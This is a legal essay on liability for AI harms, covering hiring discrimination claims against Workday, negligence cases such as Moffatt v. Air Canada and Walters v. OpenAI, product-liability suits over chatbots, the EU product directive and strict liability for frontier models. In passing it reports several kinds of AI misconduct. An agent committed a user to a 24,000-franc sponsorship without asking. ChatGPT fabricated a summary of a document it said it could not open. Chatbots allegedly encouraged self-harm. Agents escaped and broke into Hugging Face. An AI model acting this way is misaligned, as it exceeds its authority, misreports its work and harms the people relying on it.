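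Workday asked Judge Lin on 10 November to break up the age group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself a vendor "that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each customer chooses whether to switch on the AI features, that recruiters decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the people who joined. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

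Workday says that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a challenged feature and nearly 500 that did not. This is weak evidence that the tools are fair, because the people who joined the case did so after failing to get jobs, and their reports would look alike whether or not the tools made failure more likely. Workday's stronger point is that the data handed over so far contains no ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. Without comparing success rates by age, the plaintiffs cannot prove the first step of an impact claim. An expert might be able to estimate ages from graduation dates. No court has yet found that Workday's tools produce unequal results.

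### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give such cases low priority. The EEOC supported Mobley in 2024 but later deleted the guidance it had cited on AI and adverse impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

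Other agencies have also moved away from judging discrimination by impact. The Justice Department rescinded its impact rules for federally funded programmes in December 2025, and the Transportation Department rescinded part of its own in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In August the FTC gave up discrimination cases based on impact. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Withdrawing them would remove the official source of the four-fifths rule.

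Supporters of the retreat argue that impact liability encourages the discrimination it is supposed to prevent. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so a cautious employer will watch its results by race and adjust its decisions to improve them. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court held that this was intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional for this reason. The office would use unequal results only as evidence of probable intent. Under its reading, an employer need only show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and the claimant must prove that an alternative would work equally well.

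This argument is strong against quotas but hard to reconcile with the statute. Congress stated in 1991 that it was codifying business necessity as the Court had explained it in *Griggs*, which the workers won without any finding of intent. A hiring model would almost always pass the proposed test, because trying to predict good employees is rational even if the model does it badly. The opinion relies on *Ricci* as its main example and gives no figures on how often employers change decisions to improve their racial results.

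*Ricci* also poses less of a problem for a model that nobody has used yet. The Court said an employer may consider how to make a test fair before giving it. A developer can compare several models and choose one with less disparate impact before scoring any applicant, so nobody loses a promotion already earned. Some legal risk remains, because the Office of Legal Counsel regards even a neutral-looking choice as discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance.

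The law firm Epstein Becker Green writes in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that the opinion binds only the EEOC, which asked for it. Title VII has not changed, and private claimants can still sue. The opinion also does not cover age claims, such as the group claim against Workday, because age distinctions receive less constitutional scrutiny than racial ones.

The retreat still hurts claimants, who lose the help of federal investigations. On 21 July 2026 the EEOC also voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex and race (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Those reports help outsiders notice employers worth investigating, though they would not have supplied the figures missing from Mobley's case because they do not cover rejected applicants or age.

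### State laws and Colorado's reversal

Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating. A Texas law that took effect the same day instead bans AI built or used with intent to discriminate, and provides that impact alone does not prove that intent. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

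Colorado went furthest, with a 2024 AI act that would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", including unequal impact. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to stop the act, mainly on free speech grounds, and the Justice Department sought to join the case to argue that the act violated equal protection. Colorado agreed to delay enforcement, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), and in May its legislature replaced the act. State senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both versions, called the first "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

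The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and drops the duty of care. Companies must instead tell people when they use automated technology in decisions about jobs, credit, health care and similar matters, explain an adverse result within 30 days, and offer a human review where that is "commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* objects to the loss of safety and testing requirements.

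The new act still helps people who sue under existing state discrimination law. Using automated technology is no defence. A developer can be liable if a customer used its product as intended and the product materially influenced the decision, so a claimant in Mobley's position would not have to prove that the vendor was the employer's agent. A company cannot use a contract to shift liability for its own discriminatory conduct to the other party.

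The act also divides liability between developer and deployer according to their "relative fault". That is awkward for an impact claim, which a claimant can win without proving that anyone was at fault. A judge might compare how well each company tested for unequal results, so carelessness would matter again, though only in deciding who pays.

### The older clients' claim

In the home-care case, the agency would struggle to defend its model as a way of matching hours to need, because 240 of the 400 cuts were wrong. The nurse's review the agency had advertised is an obvious alternative. In a later appeal in the Boston case, the judges thought a jury could accept a similar alternative, a urine test for officers who failed the hair test.

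The review might still fail some measures of fairness. If the 210 errors a nurse would have caught were split between the age groups in the same proportion as the cuts, 133 clients over 80 and 57 younger clients would still have lost hours. The gap between the groups' cut rates would fall from 5 percentage points to about 2.4, but the older clients' rate would still be 3.5 times the younger clients' rate.

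The harder problem is finding a law that applies. Federal law on disparate impact by age mainly covers jobs. The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 covers programmes that receive federal money, but a client who sued under it could generally win only a court order, and judges might require proof of intent. Colorado's new liability rules would help only if an existing discrimination law covered age in care services. The agency would probably be exempt from Colorado's new notice and review duties, because the state's act excludes most health-care providers covered by federal medical privacy law.

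A British client would have a better claim. The Equality Act 2010 bans indirect discrimination in services as well as jobs, and the agency would have to show that using the model was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The agency could still answer an individual client's claim by showing that it would have cut her hours anyway, since some of the 280 cuts to older clients may have been correct. Younger clients who wrongly lost hours would have no age claim, because the model treated their group better.

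## Negligence: what a careful company should have known

Home-care clients who have no discrimination claim can still sue for negligence, which protects people whatever group they belong to. A client would have to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty and resulting harm. The agency couldn't defeat her claim by saying it didn't know its model was making mistakes, because the court asks whether a careful company would have known. Ayres and Balkin would extend this kind of test to AI cases where the law now requires intent.

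The law does not expect anyone to guard against a danger no reasonable person could have foreseen, and AI developers can often say honestly that nobody predicted what their model did. Krook traces this worry to Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that manufacturers cannot fairly be held responsible for learning machines whose behaviour they can neither control nor foresee. On that view, society must either ban such machines or accept a "responsibility gap".

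### This act, or this kind of act

Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent schedule operations, and the agent ranks an urgent heart patient so low that he dies waiting. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) uses this example and expects the two sides to describe such risks differently. The family would say that scheduling software sometimes ranks urgent patients too low. The developer would describe the exact chain of events, perhaps an odd combination of test results that no one had tried. Both descriptions are accurate, but the death looks foreseeable only when described the family's way.

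The torts scholar Clarence Morris observed that an accident is unforeseeable if described in detail and foreseeable if described generally, and he found no rule for choosing between the descriptions. *Foreseeability Conventions*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, argues that judges choose by habit, and that the habit varies with the field of law. In tort cases they describe the risk generally, and since at least 1875 courts have held that a defendant need not have foreseen the "precise form" of an injury to be liable. In criminal cases they look at the details. After a dust explosion killed six workers at a New York chewing gum factory, the court rejected the criminal case because it did not think that particular explosion was foreseeable, even though the owners had known that the dust might explode.

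The general approach can make a defendant liable for harm that came about in an unpredictable way. In 1959 a carelessly moored ship broke loose in Buffalo and hit another ship. The two jammed against a drawbridge and dammed the river, flooding property for miles. No one could have predicted that sequence, but Judge Henry Friendly ruled for the flooded owners because a drifting ship obviously endangers property along a river.

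Abungu wants judges to accept that autonomous agents may foreseeably injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment (pursuing goals nobody intended). The proposal targets US states where a judge can dismiss a case early by ruling that the defendant had no duty to prevent an unforeseeable harm. The *Restatement (Third)* instead leaves foreseeability out of the duty question and considers it when deciding whether the defendant took enough care (Steenson, 2023).

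Abungu's main reason is that developers choose much of the unpredictability by favouring accuracy and efficiency over making systems that people can understand. This is persuasive where a more predictable design would have worked, but weaker where nobody knows how to build one and the developer's only real choice was whether to release the system.

A description of the harm can also be too general. If "software can cause harm" were enough, every accident would be foreseeable and negligence would turn into strict liability. A sensible description is specific enough to suggest a precaution. A hospital that expects an agent to rank some urgent patients too low can have a doctor check the bottom of the list each morning, without knowing why the agent makes the mistake. The harm must also be one of the dangers that made the conduct careless. In *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner broke a rule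 requiring pens for animals on board, and the sea swept the claimant's sheep away. The claimant lost because the rule existed to stop disease from spreading.

### The cost of a nurse's review

A company does not have to remove a risk it foresees if doing so would cost too much. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was ashore, Judge Learned Hand proposed a test that US lawyers still use. A defendant is careless if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm the precaution could be expected to prevent, calculated as the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

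| The home-care case | Each cut | All 400 cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a nurse's review | $50 | $20,000 |
| Errors the review would prevent | 52.5% chance of one | 210 |
| Harm from each error | $500 | $500 |
| Harm prevented | $262.50 | $105,000 |

The agency saved $20,000 and left its clients with $105,000 of avoidable harm, so skipping the review was careless. The review would have been worth its cost even if it had caught only 40 errors.

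Even if the agency could not have known at the start of the year that 60% of the cuts would be wrong, and had good reason to expect 5%, it was careless if it never checked a sample. At a 5% error rate, a nurse who caught the same share of errors would have prevented about 18 of them, worth less than $9,000, so a $20,000 review would have looked wasteful. But checking a random sample of 40 cuts would have cost only $2,000 and, on average, turned up 21 errors. No careful agency could have gone on expecting 5% after that.

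The type of loss also matters, because judges often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence unless the parties had a close relationship. After the Buffalo flood, they rejected a claimant whose only loss was the extra expense caused by its grain being stuck on the wrong side of the wreckage. A court would probably find that the agency owed the home-care clients a duty because they depended on it, but the vendor never dealt with them and has a better defence. A client who fell because no carer came would have a stronger claim against both companies. Negligence does not cover harm that would have happened even with reasonable care, so the 30 clients whose errors a nurse would have missed need to identify another lapse, such as failing to test the model before using it.

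### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But according to a page linked in the answer, the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused a partial refund, though a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

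In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its chatbot's statement was misleading, that the airline had made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. A fraud claim would probably have failed, since nothing suggested that anyone at the airline knew what the chatbot had said.

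Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The law academic Hedley (2024) called *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Rivers, who decided the case, had no evidence about how the airline had built or tested the chatbot. He inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and from Air Canada's failure to explain it. A company that produced its test records could defend itself much better, but Air Canada would still have had to explain why nobody had compared the chatbot's answers with the airline's refund policy, an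 inexpensive check.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

The negligence claim in *Walters v. OpenAI* failed for lack of that kind of evidence. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a US gun rights group. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary of the case, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), ChatGPT accurately summarised the parts of the lawsuit that Riehl pasted in. When he sent a link instead, it replied that it could not open the document. He tried repeatedly, and it eventually produced a summary that falsely said the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that this was untrue.

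Walters sued for defamation, and on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Under Georgia law, a publisher is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonable publisher of similar skill would. Walters offered no evidence of what such a publisher would have done. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce invented answers were "industry-leading", and Walters presented no witness to contradict this.

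Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release a chatbot it knew would invent things. Cason replied that this would be strict liability, because a developer would be liable for every error however hard it had tried to avoid them. She was right about that broad argument, but Walters could have made a narrower one. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the document and then summarised it. Walters could have asked an expert whether OpenAI could have prevented that behaviour, and at what cost.

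As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases usually require. Actual malice means that the publisher knew the statement was false or was aware that it was probably false; it does not require spite. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes his argument that OpenAI's constant warnings showed its awareness. But a company can know that some answers will be false without knowing that a particular answer is, and Cason found that OpenAI had worked hard to prevent errors and to warn about them.

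Walters would have lost even with a good expert. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the accusation as fact, and Walters admitted that it had done him no harm. The law professor Eric Goldman therefore draws only limited lessons from the case in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. A much better test would be a case in which an employer believed an invented accusation and dismissed someone because of it.

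### The price of expert evidence

Few people can afford to gather the evidence that Walters' negligence claim lacked. Goldman points out that relying on industry standards raises expensive questions about what the industry is, what its standards are and whether the defendant should have adopted something better. A home-care client who lost $500 would not hire one expert to answer them, let alone match the six or more lawyers from three firms who represented OpenAI.

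Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes a "malfunction doctrine" to deal with this. If a model did something closely resembling a deliberate wrong or crime, or was clearly less safe than people could legitimately expect, a jury could decide the case without further proof of carelessness. English judges did something similar in *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), where a barrel of flour had fallen from a warehouse onto a passer-by who could not say how it happened. The company could still show the jury its tests and safeguards, so this is not strict liability. The doctrine would suit the Hugging Face break-in better than the home-care case, because nurses also misjudge how much care people need, though usually in fewer than 60% of cases.

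A jury can recognise some lapses, such as the lack of a spending limit, without understanding how the model works. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the Davos conference. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000. Yao would require developers to make agents ask before any costly or irreversible step, flag uncertain information, check that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs.

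### Users who had been warned

A company may also blame the user, sometimes fairly, for trusting a tool that came with a warning. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending them after others questioned whether they existed. Yao would put most of the blame on the lawyers if the software had labelled the citations as unverified, but would hold the developer liable if the software had presented them as real.

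A general notice that "answers may be wrong" is weaker than a specific warning because it does not help users tell which answers to check. Riehl knew the lawsuit and knew that ChatGPT could give false answers, whereas Moffatt had no reason to doubt an airline's description of its own fares. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that disclaimers will remain effective as people come to trust AI more. A developer that sells a product as dependable enough for work would struggle to argue that every customer who depends on it is careless. Under US law, a careless user usually loses only part of her compensation, although many states bar her claim if she bears about half the blame or more.

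A warning to the user also does not settle a claim by someone else. If the home-care vendor had told the agency to have a nurse check every cut, that would help the vendor and hurt the agency. But the clients would not have seen the warning or been able to act on it.

### How the standard rises

Defendants can also argue that AI is too new to have settled practices showing what a careful developer does, but courts do not treat industry custom as decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs lost two coal barges in a gale that a radio forecast would have helped them avoid. Hand held the owners liable even though most tugs carried no such radio, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting useful equipment. This also answers Goldman's concern that a company as dominant as OpenAI in effect sets its own standard. The cost–benefit test works without a custom, provided the claimant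 can name a precaution and estimate its cost.

Each published failure adds to what a careful company should know. After the break-ins of 2026, a developer that runs a hacking test without checking whether its systems are connected to the internet will struggle to claim that an attack on an outside company was unforeseeable. Lawyers can still argue over which earlier incidents are similar enough to count. This is the problem of generality again.

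Warnings sent to the company count for more. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes a complaint by a woman who says that a ChatGPT user was sending her family and colleagues defamatory reports about her, written in the style of clinical assessments. She alleges that she gave OpenAI his name and a detailed account and asked it to intervene, and that it did nothing. If she proves this, OpenAI cannot claim that it had no reason to suspect that user. California's attorney general argues similarly that OpenAI missed signs of its agents' earlier escapes.

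### Why a company may prefer not to look

A company's own tests can count against it in the same way. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, risk assessments, testing and monitoring records may help a court decide what was foreseeable. If the home-care agency had sampled its cuts, found that half were wrong and carried on, a claimant could use the report to prove carelessness, and perhaps to seek punitive damages. A claimant would have no such report to use against an agency that never sampled. Ramakrishnan warns that liability may discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks, which is especially worrying because the public relies on them to discover those risks.

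A commentary from AEI, a US think tank, argues that *Walters* creates the opposite incentive, since OpenAI's openness about ChatGPT's errors helped it win. Both incentives can exist at once, because a general warning that a model makes mistakes protects the company, while a specific finding about a particular mistake exposes it to liability. The safest course may therefore be to warn about errors in general but avoid investigating particular ones.

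Negligence law partly discourages companies from avoiding tests, since failing to test can itself be careless. US federal courts also generally bar claimants from using later repairs as proof of negligence, so a company can fix its model after an accident without supplying evidence against itself. But that rule does not cover tests run before the harm, and a company can still save money by not testing if few victims sue. The home-care agency saved $20,000 by skipping the review, and each successful claim by one of the 210 clients would cost it about $500, excluding legal fees. The agency comes out ahead unless at least 40 of them sue and win. Most will never learn that a model cut their hours, let alone that nobody checked it. For frontier AI, Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or independent experts must have the power to ensure that developers investigate their models' risks.

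## Strict liability for defective products and dangerous activities

A company that never tests its model can defeat a negligence claim if the claimant cannot prove the company was careless. Under strict liability the claimant doesn't need that proof, so the company gains less by not testing. Three doctrines matter for AI: product liability, which covers harm from defective products; the rule on abnormally dangerous activities, which covers harm from work such as blasting; and public nuisance, which covers harm to a whole community. Courts often still consider fault in product and nuisance cases, and they treat very few activities as abnormally dangerous.

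### When a design is defective

US law recognises three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect, such as a flawed brake hose, is a departure from the product's own design. A design defect affects every unit, and a warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger. Most AI claims concern design and warnings, because a harmful model usually matches its developer's design.

Courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, and many states also require the claimant to show a reasonable alternative design.

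Suppose a companion chatbot does not check its users' ages. A check would cost $1 million and prevent $3 million of harm, so the design fails the risk-utility test. The company is also negligent under Judge Hand's test, because a careful company would have spent the $1 million. The claimant in a product case still does not have to prove what the company's staff knew or how they worked, and in many states she can sue the seller as well as the maker. But she has to prove that a better design existed, which usually takes an expert. A claim over a missing warning is also close to a negligence claim, since most states require warnings only about dangers that the maker knew of or could have discovered.

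The consumer-expectations test is stricter on manufacturers. Florida's supreme court kept it in a 2015 asbestos case, *Aubin v. Union Carbide*, and refused to make claimants prove an alternative design. The test works less well for new technology, because ordinary users may have no settled idea of how safe a chatbot should be.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Product liability law applies only to products, and AI companies say they provide a service or publish words. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida considered both arguments in a lawsuit that Megan Garcia brought against Character.AI, its two founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI's app, whose chatbots play fictional characters.

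Florida's product law comes from a *Restatement* section whose examples of products are physical things, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, including in suits that blamed violent video games or *Dungeons & Dragons* for deaths. But a Florida trial judge treated Lyft's app as a product when an injured person claimed its design had distracted a driver.

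Judge Anne Conway followed the Lyft case when she held in May 2025 that Character.AI was a product as far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not as far as they arose from ideas expressed in it. The alleged defects included the lack of an age check, the lack of a way to report problems, and characters that imitated human mannerisms.

The distinction helps a claimant who can trace the harm to a feature. It is hard to apply to a chatbot, whose words are the output of its design. Garcia also complained of sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and Conway reasoned that the alleged design defects had made these possible. A defendant could reply that this reasoning would make any harmful sentence a design defect.

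Conway's rulings on Google show that what a claimant must prove about knowledge depends on the claim. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied the underlying model and taken a substantial part in building it into the app. If so, Google could be liable as a component maker, whether or not it knew of any defect. Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. Conway let that claim proceed too, but only because Garcia alleged that Google's own researchers had identified dangers in the model.

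The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive what a chatbot writes. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She refused permission for an early appeal in July 2025. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle this and other families' suits. The judge then dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (JURIST, 2026). No appeals court therefore reviewed the ruling, and it does not bind other judges.

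### Chatbot suits since *Garcia*

Other claimants have copied Garcia's approach. According to the National Law Review, a legal news site, California's courts grouped twelve suits against OpenAI in February 2026, and the claims include strict product liability, negligence and failure to warn. The order is titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), but it concerns how to manage the suits and does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

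AI companies still dispute the point. *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Google argued in May 2026, in a father's suit over his son's suicide, that product liability is a poor fit for a chatbot's changing output. OpenAI wants a federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The argument about factual information is strong under Conway's distinction, because a fact is the same whether it comes from a chatbot or a library. It would be weaker if the claimants could show that a particular feature encouraged the gunman.

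Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI also says it could not have known what the shooter planned. That is a defence to negligence, but a design claim depends on whether the product was unsafe for uses its maker could foresee, not on whether OpenAI knew about this user.

Two other developments are weaker evidence for treating software as a product than they appear. A federal judge let a suit proceed over a man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly told him that she was spying on him. But the judge was deciding whether to dismiss or pause the case because of a related state suit, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In March 2026, a California jury found against Meta and YouTube over features it considered addictive. Epstein Becker Green's *Built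 to Blame* calls this the application of "product liability logic" to algorithms. But the jury found the companies negligent in designing the features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which still had to argue that California should treat such features as products.

Claimants do not always argue that an AI system is a product. The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026 because someone had used ChatGPT to conduct a lawsuit without a lawyer. Epstein Becker Green describes the claims as interference with a contract, abuse of process and practising law without a licence, all of which present ChatGPT as the provider of a service. The insurer's loss was financial, so product liability law would probably not have covered it.

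Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) advises companies that suits relying on product law are still limited by the requirements of injury, causation and a feasible alternative design. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, his blog post on *Garcia*, the law professor Eric Goldman suggests that early victories may give claimants false hope, or that their lawyers may "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". One settled case is little evidence for either prediction.

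Yao would reserve strict product liability for an agent that, without checking, drifts from what its user asked for, and treats the companion chatbot as the clearest example. This has a practical advantage over Conway's distinction between words and design, because a court could look in the logs for the point where the conversation changed direction.

### The EU's new directive

The European Union has settled by legislation a question that US judges still dispute. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability rules. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the old rules still govern earlier products. Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date. If a state is late, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. France enacted the 1985 directive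 ten years late, in 1998.

The directive lists software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or the provider's, and its preamble names the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive does not cover free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

The EU's product liability directive also does not cover information. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), a newspaper column mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A judge may soon have to decide whether a chatbot that gives the same advice is more like the newspaper or a faulty medical app. The app seems the better comparison, because the chatbot generates its advice for one person through software that the directive covers, but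 the directive's wording does not settle the question.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to prove an alternative design. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that a court also considers the product's ability to go on learning after its release, so a developer may be liable for a model's later behaviour.

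The directive covers fewer losses than its definition of a product might suggest:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Earnings or care costs that follow from an injury | Yes |
| Damage to property | Yes, except the product itself and property used only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless used for work |
| Loss of a job, loan or service, without an injury | No |
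| Discrimination or a breach of privacy | Not by itself |

Only people can claim, so a company such as Hugging Face could not use the directive after a break-in.

The manufacturer is liable first, along with the maker of a defective component, such as a model inside another company's app. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can sue its importer or its representative in the EU. A distributor is liable if it fails to identify one of these companies, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. A company that substantially modifies a product, possibly by retraining a model for a new purpose, becomes a manufacturer itself. A deployer that only uses the product is not among the liable parties.

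A manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product, unless the cause was an update under its control or its failure to supply a safety update. It can also show that the law required the defective feature, or that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may abolish this last defence. The last defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available, so a company cannot rely on what its own engineers knew. The directive also makes it easier to prove defect and cause, through disclosure and presumptions, and prevents companies from excluding liability by contract.

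### Abnormally dangerous activities

A product liability claimant has to prove a defect, but for a few activities she has to prove only that the activity harmed her in the way that makes it dangerous. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable, although he had not been careless himself.

Under the *Restatement (Third)*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it meets two conditions:

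1. It creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.
2. It is not in common usage.

Blasting qualifies. Driving does not, because it kills many people despite reasonable care but almost everyone does it.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that strict liability for dangerous activities should cover the training and release of some advanced AI systems, because developers do not know how to predict these systems' abilities or make their goals reliable. A developer may therefore take every known precaution and still leave a serious risk. In a negligence case, a court would ask whether the developer skipped a precaution, but would rarely ask whether it should have built the system at all.

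Weil would also let courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a company risked a disaster too large for any company to pay for. The threat of compensation cannot properly deter such disasters. Suppose a rogue agent does $10 million of damage, and the incident shows that the developer had taken a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster. The expected cost of that disaster was also $10 million, so the developer would pay $20 million in total. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or similar misconduct, and Weil would drop that requirement in these cases.

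Common usage is an obvious difficulty, since hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. Weil can answer that the dangerous activity is training and releasing frontier models, which only a handful of companies do. But the *Restatement*'s commentary treats electricity supply as common even when a single utility runs the wires, because the wires reach nearly every home, and AI models look increasingly similar to electricity in this respect. Weil's answer is better for unreleased models, which the public does not use.

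Another reply comes from the 1990 case *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid*. A railway tank car had leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago, and Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable because ordinary care can prevent such leaks. He reasoned that strict liability is for dangers that care cannot remove, where the best response may be to do less of the activity or move it elsewhere. The Hugging Face attack fits his description of an ordinary accident quite well, because completely disconnecting the test from the internet would probably have prevented it. An agent that escaped from a well-built closed environment would support Weil's argument much better.

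US appeals courts have also refused to treat selling handguns as abnormally dangerous, because the harm comes from what buyers do with them. A developer could cite those cases in its defense when a criminal misuses its model, but not when the model causes harm that no user wanted. Weil's proposal is therefore most convincing for the narrow group of cases in which a highly capable system does something nobody wanted and injures someone despite good safeguards. As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have applied the doctrine to AI.

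### Florida's complaint and public nuisance

On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court. Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten claims. Four rely on the state's consumer protection act, under which a "willful" violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The act's definition of wilful includes a company that should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so constructive knowledge is enough. The other six set the main theories of liability side by side:

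| Claim | State of mind required | What Florida alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | None | OpenAI tested ChatGPT too little and gave inadequate warnings |
| Gross negligence | Conscious disregard of a danger | Altman pushed out the GPT-4o model without enough safety review |
| Defective design | None | ChatGPT is less safe than users expect, and safer designs existed |
| Failure to warn | Knowledge or constructive knowledge of the danger | OpenAI never warned that ChatGPT might suggest self-harm |
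| Fraud | Knowledge that a statement was false, or recklessness | OpenAI said ChatGPT keeps teenagers safe "by default" |
| Public nuisance | Depends on the conduct behind it | The conduct in the other nine claims damaged public health |

The fraud claim is the weakest as drafted because Florida alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, and "should have known" amounts only to carelessness. The design claim does not require knowledge, but Florida alleges it there too, perhaps because the state may seek punitive damages.

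The design claim uses both tests. Florida says that ordinary users would not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm, which suits the consumer-expectations test well. The alternative designs it proposes are much less precise. They include a chatbot without the harmful features, more safety testing, and keeping the safety teams that OpenAI dissolved. Testing and staffing are part of how a company operates, not features of its product, so this part is in substance a negligence claim. A specific feature, such as an age check or a rule that ends conversations about self-harm and directs the user to a person who can help, would give a jury an alternative to compare with the existing chatbot.

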